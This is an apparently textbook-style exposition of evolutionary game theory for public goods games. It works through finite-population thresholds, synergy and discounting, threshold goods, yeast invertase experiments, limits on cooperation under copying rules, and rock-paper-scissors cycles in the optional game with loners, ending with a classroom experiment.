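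If individuals also mutate, switching strategy at random with probability μ = 0.01, the population with N = 5 and r = 3 settles at 2.5 percent cooperators instead of zero.

### How a finite population moves the threshold

In a finite population nobody can be their own co-player, which favours defectors here as it does in the donation game. With Z individuals, a defector has (N − 1)/(Z − 1) more contributing co-players on average than a cooperator, and the payoff gap becomes

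f − g = c[r(Z − N)/(N(Z − 1)) − 1].

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if

r > N(Z − 1)/(Z − N).

For groups of five, the threshold depends on the population size as follows:

| Population size Z | 6 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for r | 25 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Suppose that r = 6 and Z = 20. By contributing, a player gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The four co-players gain 1.2 each, or 4.8 in total, an average of 0.25 across the other 19 members of the population. The contributor therefore gains less than the average competitor, and selection depends on relative success. Hauert and McAvoy describe withholding here as spite, since a defector gives up some payoff and thereby makes everyone else lose more. If the group is the whole population, cooperators earn c less than defectors, however large r is.

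The payoff gap between cooperators and defectors does not depend on the number of cooperators, so the fixation formula for Fermi imitation in the donation game applies here too. With N = 5, Z = 20, c = 1 and selection strength w = 1, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.029 at r = 6 and 0.114 at r = 7, compared with 0.05 under neutral drift.

### Synergy and discounting

So far, every contribution has added the same amount to the pool. Archetti and Scheuring (2011) write in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* that they know of no public good with this property outside behavioural experiments. For example, the benefit of an enzyme usually levels off as its concentration rises, and a hunt may fail unless enough animals join it.

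Let P(k) be what each member receives from the pool when k members contribute. A player with j contributing co-players gets P(j + 1) − c by contributing and P(j) by withholding. The average payoff gap is therefore

f − g = average of [P(j + 1) − P(j)] − c,

where the average runs over the binomial distribution of j. Selection favours cooperators if a player's own contribution adds more than c to that player's share on average.

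*Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) models a game in which each further contribution is worth a fixed multiple h of the one before. The first adds rc/N to every member's payoff, the second adds hrc/N, the third h²rc/N, and so on. Returns diminish if h < 1 (discounting) and grow if h > 1 (synergy), while h = 1 gives the linear game.

A player with j contributing co-players adds (rc/N)hʲ by contributing. To average hʲ, consider the co-players one at a time. Each multiplies the value of the player's contribution by h with probability x and leaves it unchanged otherwise, which is a factor of 1 − x + hx on average. Because the N − 1 co-players are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

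f − g = c[(r/N)(1 − x + hx)^(N−1) − 1].

Setting this to zero gives the interior equilibrium:

x* = [1 − (N/r)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − h).

The gap either rises or falls steadily with x, so there is at most one such equilibrium. Whether it exists and whether it is stable depend on the first and last contributions. If the first contribution is worth more to the contributor than it costs, rare cooperators spread among defectors. If the last is worth less to the contributor than it costs, rare defectors spread among cooperators. In the examples below, N = 5 and the first contribution adds 2 to each member's payoff.

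| Cost c | h | Fifth contribution adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.63 | Defectors take over |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.63 | Coexistence at 64% cooperators |
| 1 | 4/3 | 6.32 | Cooperators take over |
| 3 | 4/3 | 6.32 | Bistability: cooperators need more than 32% |

In the second row r is 10, so N/r = 0.5. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, and x* = 0.159/0.25 = 0.64. This equilibrium is stable because contributors earn more than defectors when contributors are scarce and less when they are common, as in the snowdrift game. Everyone earns 4 there, which is more than the zero they would earn if all defected but less than the 5.1 they would earn if all contributed.

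In the fourth row r is 10/3, so N/r = 1.5. The fourth root of 1.5 is 1.107, and x* = (−0.107)/(−0.333) = 0.32. A contribution of 3 returns 2 to the first contributor and 6.32 to the fifth. The equilibrium is unstable and separates populations that end in full cooperation from those that end in full defection.

Pairwise games already produce these four outcomes, but group size helps determine which one occurs. With r = 10 and h = 3/4, cooperators take over in groups of up to four. They settle at 64 percent in groups of five and at 13 percent in groups of eight, and they vanish in groups of ten or more.

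In a large population, the Moran process, Fermi imitation and best reply lead to the same stable states as the replicator equation, as they do in pairwise games with two strategies.

### Threshold goods and several equilibria

Some goods need a minimum number of contributors. Suppose that every member of the group receives b if at least k members contribute, and nothing otherwise. A player's contribution then makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 co-players contribute, so

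f − g = b C(N − 1, k − 1) x^(k−1)(1 − x)^(N−k) − c.

For k between 2 and N − 1, the chance that a player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is small when cooperators are rare, because the group will almost certainly miss it anyway. The chance is also small when cooperators are common, because the group will almost certainly reach the threshold without the player's help. In between, it rises to a single peak at x = (k − 1)/(N − 1). If b times the chance at this peak is above c, the gap changes sign twice and there are two interior equilibria, the lower one unstable and the upper one stable.

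The smallest example has three players and a threshold of two. The gap is 2bx(1 − x) − c, which is zero at

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2c/b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the two solutions are 0.21 and 0.79. Cooperators die out if they start below 21 percent of the population and otherwise settle at 79 percent. If the cost rises above 1.5, the two equilibria meet and disappear, and the population falls to full defection. Lowering the cost again does not bring cooperation back, because full defection remains stable. Archetti and Scheuring point out this hysteresis, which cannot occur in the linear game.

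In groups of five with the same b and c, the required number of contributors matters a great deal:

| Contributors required | Unstable equilibrium | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 24% |
| 2 | 12% | 41% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 59% | 88% |
| 5 | 76% | None; full cooperation is stable |

The first row is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough, as when a single animal gives the alarm. Its equilibrium is x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Members of larger groups volunteer so much less often that the chance that nobody volunteers rises, from 11 percent in groups of two to 25 percent in groups of five. It approaches c/b, or 33 percent, in very large groups.

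Real benefits seldom jump from nothing to everything at an exact number of contributors. Archetti and Scheuring use an S-shaped benefit curve that can range from a straight line to a sudden step. They find that unless the curve is almost straight, its steepness hardly affects where the equilibria lie, so the step is a good approximation for many smoother cases.

The number of equilibria depends on the list of what the first, second and later contributions each add to a member's payoff. As x rises, the average gives more weight to later entries, so f − g changes sign at most as many times as the list crosses c. The list crosses c at most once if returns steadily fall or rise, and can cross it twice if the benefit is S-shaped. An irregular list can cross it up to N − 1 times. This is also the largest possible number of interior equilibria, because f − g is a polynomial in x of degree N − 1.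 Stable and unstable equilibria alternate.

Hauert and colleagues show that even steady discounting or synergy can produce more than one equilibrium if the two types benefit differently from the pool. This happens, for instance, if defectors compete with one another for their share, which makes defection less rewarding where it is common.

### Groups of more than one size

People and animals interact in groups of different sizes. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) models individuals who play a game of one size with probability 1 − θ and of another size with probability θ. Each size has its own h, and the payoff gap is the weighted average of the gaps in the two games.

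If both games have discounting, or both have synergy, mixing them only shifts the boundaries between the four outcomes. If one has discounting and the other synergy, two interior equilibria can appear. Suppose that r = 2.1 for both sizes, that contributions in pairs lose half their value each time (h = 1/2), and that contributions in groups of three triple in value (h = 3):

| Games played | Outcome |
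|---|---|
| Only pairs | Coexistence at 10% cooperators |
| Only groups of three | Cooperators take over from above 10%, defectors from below |
| Nine pairs for every group of three | Coexistence at 9% from below 60%, full cooperation from above |

In the mixed case, rare cooperators can spread because the first contributor in a pair gets back slightly more than they put in. Discounting soon halts their increase. Once cooperators exceed 60 percent of the population, groups of three with two or three contributors are common enough for synergy to outweigh the discounting in pairs. Llabrés and colleagues prove that a mixture of two group sizes has at most two isolated interior equilibria. Their model keeps the mix of sizes constant, whereas in games that people can decline to play, the mix changes with the population.

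### When the multiplier depends on the number of contributors

Economies of scale are easier to express by letting the multiplier itself change. Hauert and McAvoy let it move in a straight line from r₁ for a single contributor to r_N when everyone contributes. The total return is then quadratic in the number of contributors, and the interior equilibrium is

x* = (N − r₁) / (2(r_N − r₁)).

Full cooperation can be stable here even if the multiplier never exceeds N. With N = 8, r₁ = 2 and r_N = 8, cooperators take over from any starting frequency above 50 percent. The eighth contributor raises the multiplier from 7.1 to 8 for all eight contributions, which returns 1.75 times its own contribution. Full cooperation is stable exactly when 2r_N − r₁ > N.

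Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, allow the multiplier to depend on the number of contributors in any way at all. They consider finite populations under Fermi imitation with weak selection and rare mutations. In the long run, the share of cooperators depends only on the multiplier in groups where everyone contributes, and it exceeds one half if

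r_N > N(Z − 1)/(Z − N).

This is the same threshold as for a constant multiplier. The other multipliers drop out when one adds up the payoff gap over every possible composition of the population, from one cooperator to Z − 1. Over that whole range, cooperators and defectors find themselves equally often in groups with one contributor, with two, and so on up to N − 1, so whatever these groups produce cancels out. Only cooperators ever belong to groups in which all N members contribute. The sum of the gaps is

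S = c[r_N(Z − N)/N − (Z − 1)].

The result can differ sharply from that of the replicator equation. Let N = 5, Z = 100 and c = 1, and suppose that the multiplier is 6 if all five contribute and 1.1 otherwise. Under the replicator equation, cooperators must start above 63 percent to take over, so a random start is more likely to end in full defection. But S = 15, and with w = 0.01 and rare mutations, cooperators make up 54 percent of the population in the long run. This happens because fixation probabilities depend on the size of payoff differences as well as their sign, and cooperators have a disadvantage of 0.78 when rare but an advantage of 4.1 when nearly everyone cooperates.

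Under Fermi imitation, the condition holds even when selection is not weak. A single cooperator's chance of taking over is exactly e^(wS) times a single defector's, so if mutations are rare enough, the long-run share of cooperators is 1/(1 + e^(−wS)). At w = 0.1, this share is 82 percent. Mutations must be even rarer in games with stable coexistence, because a population under strong selection can stay mixed for an extremely long time after a single mutation.

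### Yeast growing on sucrose

Experiments have shown coexistence in baker's yeast. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) explains that some strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. Other strains lack a working copy of the gene, so they avoid the metabolic burden of making the enzyme but still consume the sugars it releases. When Jeff Gore and colleagues grew producers and non-producers together on sucrose in 2009, the two types coexisted, as in a snowdrift game.

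The outcome depends on the cost of making invertase and on how much of the released sugar a producer captures before it diffuses away. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* uses this system to test its method and distinguishes three outcomes: producers win, non-producers win, or the two coexist.

Producers and non-producers can coexist only if producers capture some of the sugar for themselves. In a well-stirred culture all cells share one pool, as if the group were the whole population, so without the captured sugar producers would always grow more slowly than non-producers. Coexistence also requires that extra sugar adds less to a cell's growth when the cell already has plenty. Suppose, for illustration, that growth equals the square root of the sugar available, that a producer captures 0.04 units for itself, and that making the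 enzyme lowers growth by 0.1. With no sugar in the shared pool, a producer grows at √0.04 − 0.1 = 0.1 and a non-producer does not grow at all. With one unit in the pool, the captured sugar raises growth by only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 lost by making the enzyme. The two types grow equally fast when the pool holds 0.0225 units, and the population settles at the mix of types that keeps the pool at that level.

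An earlier experiment by Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano fits this account. According to Hauert and colleagues, it showed that cells that didn't produce the enzyme had an advantage only when a substantial fraction of the other cells did.

In the synergy and discounting model, a population at the stable mixture would be better off if everyone contributed, but MacLean and colleagues conclude from experiments and a mathematical model that yeast populations can do best when they contain some non-producers. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes another yeast in which single cells attach themselves to sinking clusters built by others. The single cells benefit less when the population is sparse, because they meet fewer clusters.

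### Why copying can cap cooperation at one half

In a large population with random groups, cooperators take over the linear game once r exceeds N. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, study the opposite extreme, in which the whole population is a single group. They allow players to contribute different amounts and prove that, under a broad class of copying rules including the Moran process and Fermi imitation, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average in the long run, however large r is.

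The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every defector earns more than every cooperator in any given state of the population. In a public goods game with one group this always holds, because everyone receives the same share of the pool and only cooperators have paid.
- The chance of switching to a strategy depends only on current payoffs. It rises with the payoffs of those who use that strategy and does not rise with anyone else's.
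- If all payoffs were equal, the rule would favour neither strategy, and starting with more cooperators would not lead to fewer later.
- Mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy.

The proof compares the actual process with a neutral one in which everyone earns the same. By symmetry, cooperators make up half of the neutral population on average. In the actual process, defectors earn more, so every switch to cooperation is less likely than in the neutral process and every switch to defection is more likely. We can therefore run the two processes side by side, matching their random choices so that anyone who cooperates in the actual population also cooperates in the neutral one. The actual population then never has more cooperators than the neutral one, so cooperators make up at most half of it on average.

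Under Fermi imitation, r has no effect, because the shared return cancels when two players compare payoffs. With eight players, c = 1, w = 0.1 and very rare mutations, cooperators make up 33 percent of the population in the long run, whether r is 2 or 200.

The first assumption is the restrictive one. If groups of five form at random in a population of 100, a defector in one group can earn less than a cooperator in another. With a constant multiplier of 6, c = 1, w = 0.01 and rare mutations, Fermi imitation then leads to 54 percent cooperators. So the cap comes from combining copying with a pool that everyone shares.

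Players can exceed the cap if they judge a strategy by its effect on their own payoff. Under introspection, a randomly chosen player compares their current payoff with what they would earn by switching while everyone else kept the same strategy, and switches with the Fermi probability. In the linear game with equal contributions, moving from defection to cooperation changes a player's payoff by d = c(r/N − 1), whatever the others do. Without mutation, each player therefore cooperates with long-run probability 1/(1 + e^(−wd)). This probability crosses one half at r = N, and population size does not shift the threshold because other players' payoffs do not affect the decision.

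Under the aspiration rule, a player compares the current payoff with a fixed target and is more likely to switch strategy the further the payoff falls below it. A population of just two players shows how this can favour cooperation. Let c = 1, r = 3 and w = 2, with a target of 1. If only one player contributes, the contributor earns 0.5, which is below the target, while the defector earns 1.5 and usually keeps its strategy. Two defectors earn nothing and soon switch, but two cooperators earn 2 each and seldom do, so the pair spends much of its time cooperating. The table compares the three rules at two values of r.

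| Rule | Cooperators at r = 1.5 | Cooperators at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi imitation, very rare mutations | 12% | 12% |
| Aspiration, target 1 | 47% | 64% |
| Introspection | 38% | 73% |

Neither rule exceeds the cap at r = 1.5, where contributors get back less than they put in. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of two to eight. The Moran process and Fermi imitation never gave more than half cooperators in 28,000 parameter combinations each. Introspection and aspiration exceeded one half in 90 percent of the combinations with r above N and in none with r below N. Introspection and aspiration thus remove an obstacle that copying creates, but they don't lead most players to cooperate when each person gains by withholding.

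Aspiration also promotes cooperation less than introspection does. If the target is so low that defectors reach it, they have little reason to change, and if it is so high that even cooperators miss it, everyone keeps switching and cooperation stays near one half. In simulations with 100 players and r = 1.3N, aspiration led to only slightly more than half cooperators, while introspection led to clearly more.

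Foster and colleagues also studied a group of eight in which some players followed the Moran process and the rest used introspection. With r above N, enough introspective players raised cooperation above one half, and the number needed grew as the Moran players responded more strongly to payoffs. With r below N, introspective players reduced cooperation.

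## The optional public goods game: cycles of cooperators, defectors and loners

People can often stay out of a joint project if they expect too little from it. In 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the example of a hunter who can join others in hunting a stag or go after a hare alone. In *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) added this choice to the public goods game by including loners, who decline to play and receive a fixed payoff s.

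From time to time, N randomly chosen individuals are invited to play. Cooperators join and contribute, defectors join without contributing, and loners stay out and get a payoff s. Individuals follow their strategies regardless of who else joins. If only one of the N joins, there is no game, and that individual also gets s. This payoff lies between zero and (r − 1)c, so loners earn more than players in an all-defector group but less than players in an all-cooperator group.

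A defector earns more than the rest in a population of cooperators, and a loner earns more than the rest in a population of defectors. Cooperators can in turn spread among loners, which completes a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. This last step is surprising because a cooperator always earns less than a defector in the same group.

### Payoffs when group size varies

Let n be the number of individuals who join, and let p = x/(x + y) be the share of cooperators among those willing to play. A defector in a group of n has n − 1 co-players, each of whom contributes with probability p. Each contribution is worth rc/n to the defector, so the defector earns rcp(1 − 1/n) on average.

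The group size n is random, because each of the other N − 1 invited individuals is a loner with probability z. The average of 1/n works out as (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z)). With probability z^(N−1) nobody else joins and the defector gets s, so the defectors' average payoff is

g = sz^(N−1) + rcp[1 − (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))].

A cooperator in the same position pays c and gets back rc/n from that contribution, at a net cost of c(1 − r/n). Averaging this cost over all group sizes from 2 to N gives the cooperators' payoff:

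f = g − cF(z), where F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

Loners always earn s. The defectors' payoff minus the cooperators' payoff, cF(z), depends on how many loners there are but not on s or on the ratio of cooperators to defectors.

With N = 5, r = 3 and c = s = 1, contributing raises a player's own payoff in a pair, leaves it unchanged in a group of three and lowers it in larger groups. The table shows how contributing becomes more favourable as loners make small groups more common.

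| Number who join, including the player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Defectors' average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost of contributing | No game | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | |
| Probability with 20% loners | 0.2% | 2.6% | 15.4% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 0.25 |
| Probability with 46% loners | 4.5% | 21.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 8.5% | 0.00 |
| Probability with 80% loners | 41.0% | 41.0% | 15.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% | −0.20 |

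If r is between 2 and N, the net cost of contributing changes sign once as the group gets larger. As in the compulsory game, averaging over a binomial distribution cannot add sign changes, so F(z) is zero at exactly one share of loners, z*. Defectors earn more than cooperators below z* and less above it. If r is 2 or less, contributing costs more than it returns in every group larger than two and at best breaks even in a pair, so F(z) is positive unless everyone is a loner.

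### Simpson's paradox

Suppose that most people are loners, so most games are between two players, and that half of those willing to play are cooperators. With r = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.5.

In a mixed pair, the only kind in which the two types meet, the defector earns 1 more than the cooperator. But across all pairs, cooperators average (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 and defectors average (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75. In the compulsory game, this reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, can occur only if r is larger than N. With loners it can occur at a lower r, because many groups have fewer than N members.

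Cooperators do not need to recognise or seek out one another for this to happen. In a pair, a contribution returns 1.5 to the contributor, but in a group of five it returns only 0.6, which is less than its cost.

### From three shares to two variables

The motion of the population is easier to follow through p and z than through x, y and z. The odds of cooperation among participants grow at the rate f − g, so

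dp/dt = −cp(1 − p)F(z).

For the share of loners, we need the average payoff of those willing to play. Each contribution costs c and produces rc for the group as a whole, a net gain of (r − 1)c. Participants therefore earn (r − 1)cp on average whenever a game takes place. Comparing this with s gives

dz/dt = [s − (r − 1)cp] z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)).

The share of cooperators among participants, p, rises when the share of loners, z, is above z* and falls when z is below it. Loners increase when p is below p* = s/((r − 1)c), because participants then earn less than loners, and decrease when p is above it. If r is between 2 and N, the only interior equilibrium is at z = z* and p = p*.

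In the example, F(z) = (1 − z)(0.4 − 0.2z − 0.8z² − 1.4z³), which is zero at z* ≈ 0.461, and p* is 1/2. The equilibrium therefore has about 27 percent cooperators, 27 percent defectors and 46 percent loners, and all three types earn 1.

### Why every orbit is closed

The two equations show that the population moves around the equilibrium, but not whether it spirals inwards, spirals outwards or returns to where it started. To settle this, Hauert and colleagues divide both right-hand sides by p(1 − p)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) in their 2004 analysis. This expression is positive, so dividing by it changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path itself. The equations become

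dp/dt = −V′(z), where V′(z) = cF(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))],

dz/dt = U′(p), where U′(p) = [s − (r − 1)cp]/[p(1 − p)].

Let U and V be functions with these derivatives, and let H = U(p) + V(z). As the population moves, H changes at the rate

U′(p) dp/dt + V′(z) dz/dt = −U′(p)V′(z) + V′(z)U′(p) = 0.

H therefore stays at its initial value. Physicists call a system of this form Hamiltonian. A frictionless pendulum is another example, and its conserved quantity is energy.

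Think of H as the height of a landscape over the square of possible values of p and z. In the p direction,

U(p) = s ln p + [(r − 1)c − s] ln(1 − p),

which rises up to p*, falls after it and goes to minus infinity at both ends. V has the same shape around z* if r is between 2 and N. Near z = 0 it behaves like c(1 − r/N) ln z and near z = 1 like c(r/2 − 1) ln(1 − z), so both conditions on r are necessary for it to go to minus infinity at both ends. The landscape is then a single hill with its summit at the equilibrium, and the contour lines are closed loops. A population that starts with all three strategies follows one of these loops, and since there is no rest point on it, it keeps going round.

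In the example, U(p) = ln p + ln(1 − p), and we can find the turning points of a cycle by looking for other points with the same value of H. A population that starts with 45 percent cooperators, 45 percent defectors and 10 percent loners passes through these states:

| Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 10% | Groups are large, so defectors gain on cooperators |
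| 11% | 43% | 46% | Participants earn less than loners, so more people stay out |
| 7% | 7% | 85% | Groups are small, so cooperators gain on defectors |
| 43% | 11% | 46% | Participants earn more than loners, so more people join |

The population then returns to the first row. Cycles close to the equilibrium take about 18 time units.

### When the population returns to all loners

If r is 2 or less, cooperators always earn less than defectors, so p falls towards zero. Participants eventually earn less than s, and the population ends up with only loners. This includes every optional two-player game in which r is less than N.

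Cooperation can still spread briefly from the final state. With N = 5, r = 1.8, c = 1 and s = 0.5, participants earn more than loners when more than 62.5 percent of participants are cooperators. If a few cooperators and even fewer defectors appear by chance in a population of loners, both can increase at first. Defectors then outgrow cooperators, participants come to earn less than loners, and the loners take over again.

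The cycles for larger r depend on contributors receiving a share of their own contributions. *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism* (De Silva, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) reports that a colleague called the role of small groups a "sleight of hand", because contributing to a small enough group is no sacrifice. The paper studies a version in which each contribution benefits only the other participants. Contributing then lowers a player's payoff by c in a group of any size, and 1 − z^(N−1) replaces F(z). This expression is positive for every z below 1, so there is no interior equilibrium for any r, and every mixed population returns to all loners.

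### Long-run payoffs and the effects of r and s

The share of loners returns to its starting value after a complete cycle, so its per-head growth rate averages zero over the cycle. Since this rate is s − m, where m is the population's average payoff, m must average s. The same argument applies to x and y, so cooperators and defectors also earn s on average.

Optional participation thus raises the long-run payoff from zero in the compulsory game to s. But people do no better than if everyone were a loner. In the example, they earn 1 on average, half of what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

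The average of p over a cycle is p*, regardless of the starting point. The average share of loners varies with the starting point, and in numerical calculations Hauert and colleagues found that it is higher on wider cycles. Near the all-loner state, participants rarely find anyone to play with, so everyone earns about s and the population changes slowly.

Changing the payoffs moves the equilibrium in unexpected ways. The first row of the table is the running example with c = 1, and each later row changes one number.

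| Parameters | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5, r = 3, s = 1 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 1 |
| r = 2.2 | 14% | 3% | 83% | 1 |
| r = 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 1 |
| s = 1.5 | 40% | 13% | 46% | 1.5 |
| N = 10 | 12% | 12% | 76% | 1 |

Raising r makes each contribution more productive, but it always lowers the share of cooperators among participants. At equilibrium, participants must earn exactly s, and a higher r lets them do so with a smaller share of cooperators. In the whole population, going from r = 3 to r = 4 nearly doubles the share of defectors and barely changes the share of cooperators. At lower values of r, the cooperators' share of the population can still grow with r, as it does between 2.2 and 3, because fewer people stay out.

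Raising s, the reward for staying out, leaves the share of loners unchanged, because that share is determined by F(z) = 0, which doesn't include s. Participants have to earn more to match the loners, which requires a larger share of cooperators among them. Inviting more people at once increases the share of loners and leaves the ratio of cooperators to defectors the same.

### Why the closed orbits are fragile

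The orbits close only because the effects that would push the population inwards or outwards cancel exactly. Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics "highly degenerate" for this reason. A small change in the payoffs or the selection model can stop the orbits from closing, even if the three strategies still beat one another in the same order.

In a very large population, the Moran process changes only the speed of the motion, as it does with two strategies, so the orbits remain closed.

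Under "imitate the better", the size of payoff differences has no effect, so the population moves at different relative speeds in different parts of the cycle. For the payoffs in the example, Hauert and colleagues again show closed orbits around the equilibrium. With other payoffs, the equilibrium can attract or repel nearby populations.

Best reply gives a clearer result, since the population spirals into the equilibrium. Under copying rules, a strategy that has just become best grows slowly if few people use it, so the old trend continues for a while. Under best reply, everyone who reconsiders adopts the new best strategy, however rare it is, so the population changes course at once. A population that starts close to all defectors first moves to all loners. It can get stuck there, because someone who joins alone earns s, the same as a loner, so no strategy is better than any other. It then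 needs random shocks to start moving towards the equilibrium.

Discrete generations have the opposite effect. Each step follows the direction of the orbit at its starting point, but the orbit curves, so the step ends slightly outside it. In the continuous model, small deviations from the equilibrium rotate at about 0.34 radians per time unit without growing. With discrete generations and a background payoff B, each generation rotates them by about 0.34/(1 + B) radians and enlarges them slightly. At B = 10, a small cycle takes about 200 generations, and its width grows by about 10 percent per cycle. A larger B makes the steps smaller and the growth slower.

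Mutation pulls the population inwards. In the example, if individuals in the continuous model switch at a rate of 0.01 to a strategy chosen at random from the three, small cycles shrink by about a fifth each time around.

In a finite population, chance moves the population from one orbit to another, and selection does not bring it back. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of tutorials and simulations, the oscillations in a finite, well-mixed population grow until only one strategy remains. The cycle ends when the first strategy is lost. Defectors then usually take over if loners were lost, loners if cooperators were lost, and cooperators if defectors were lost.

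### How rare mutations divide the time

Mutation brings lost strategies back, so a finite population keeps moving between the three uniform states. If mutations are rare enough, the rare-mutation method gives the share of time it spends in each. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, calculate these shares for strong imitation, the limit of Fermi imitation as w goes to infinity. In this limit, a player always copies someone who earns more, never copies someone who earns less, and copies someone who earns the same with probability 1/2.

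Each mutant is equally likely to use either of the two strategies that the rest of the population doesn't use. Only one of the two can take over:

| Everyone is a | Successful mutant | Chance of this type | Chance that it takes over | Chance of leaving per mutation | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 25% |
| Defector | Loner | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 25% |
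| Loner | Cooperator | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50% |

A defector among cooperators earns more than they do, and a loner among defectors earns s while they earn nothing, so under strong imitation each reaches fixation. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns s like everyone else, so the next change is equally likely to remove the cooperator or to add a second one. Two cooperators can play together, so on average they earn more than s and take over. Two defectors earn nothing by playing together, so defectors cannot spread among loners.

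The population can only cycle in one direction, so in the long run it leaves each state equally often. The time it spends in a state is therefore inversely proportional to the chance of leaving per mutation, which gives the ratio 2 : 2 : 4. *Sanctions as honest signals* gives the same explanation for why loners are the most common strategy in simulations that also include punishers: the first mutant has to reproduce before it can benefit from the game.

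The 25, 25 and 50 percent split does not depend on r, s or N, as long as the payoffs keep their order. Sigmund and colleagues derive it for the version in which contributions benefit only others. In that version, the replicator equation leads from every mixed start back to all loners, but a finite population spends a quarter of its time in full cooperation because new cooperators appear when no defectors are left to exploit them.

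Under weaker selection, the three takeovers no longer have such simple probabilities. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, used the Moran process with Z = 100, a selection strength of 0.249 and the payoffs of the running example. The next table compares their result with the other two.

| Model | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
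| Replicator equation, at equilibrium | 27% | 27% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Rare mutation, strong imitation | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Rare mutation, Moran process | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.26 |

In the Moran process, a loner takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.25, while a defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability only 0.08, so the population leaves full defection about three times as fast as it leaves full cooperation. The probabilities differ because a loner earns 1 more than the defectors around it, but a defector earns only about 0.4 more than the cooperators around it. Cooperators take over a population of loners with probability 0.07.

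The average payoff in the last row is higher than the loner's payoff of 1, so the rule that nobody does better than loners in the long run does not hold when mutations are rare. Under strong imitation, the average payoff is (r − 1)c/4 + s/2. This happens to equal s in the example, but at r = 4 it would be 1.25. More productive contributions therefore raise the long-run average payoff here, whereas they do not affect it in the closed orbits of the replicator equation.

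### An experiment with 280 students

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) reports an experiment on whether people cycle through the three strategies in the predicted order. In the experiment, 280 first-semester biology students played 57 rounds in 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer program selected six of the 14, who could take a safe €1.25 or join the game. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The program multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the total equally among those who had joined. If only one student joined, that student received the safe payment.

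Decisions were anonymous, and everyone in the group saw the choices and payoffs on a screen after each round. The experimenters told the students that the program sometimes used recorded strategies from earlier sessions, to make the population seem larger. Contributing returned more than it cost in groups of up to three.

For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented results. It showed loners 79 percent of the time in six groups, cooperators 61 percent of the time in eight, and defectors 64 percent of the time in six. The students' choices in round eight followed the predicted order. Those who had seen mostly loners most often cooperated, those who had seen mostly cooperators most often defected, and those who had seen mostly defectors most often stayed out.

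From round eight onwards, the screen showed the real choices. Over the next 50 rounds, changes in the most common strategy followed the predicted order significantly more often than the reverse order. Cooperation also lasted, making up about 30 percent of choices in rounds 21 to 35 of this period and 29 percent in rounds 36 to 50.

The averages were less close to the model's predictions:

| | Predicted | Observed |
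|---|---|---|
| Loners | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Cooperators' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the cooperators' payoff. Semmann and colleagues suggest that defectors earned more than expected because there were fewer of them than at the equilibrium.

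The experiment supports the ranking of payoffs that drives the cycle, but most of its results provide little evidence about the update rule. The replicator equation, "imitate the better" and best reply all predict the same order of strategies and have the same interior equilibrium. They differ in whether the cycles persist, grow or die out, which is hard to see in 50 rounds with only six choices each. To make the cycles visible, Semmann and colleagues aligned the groups at the round in which a given strategy peaked and averaged the rounds that followed. The averaged waves weaken over ten rounds, but they would weaken even if every group kept cycling at full strength, because the groups gradually drift out of phase.

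Round eight is more informative. Suppose the screen showed four loners, one cooperator and one defector. The defector would have earned €2.25, each loner €1.25 and the cooperator €1.00. Anyone who copied a better earner would have become a defector or a loner, but students who had seen mostly loners most often cooperated. We would expect this from people who work out that contributing pays in a small group, so it favours best reply over simple copying.

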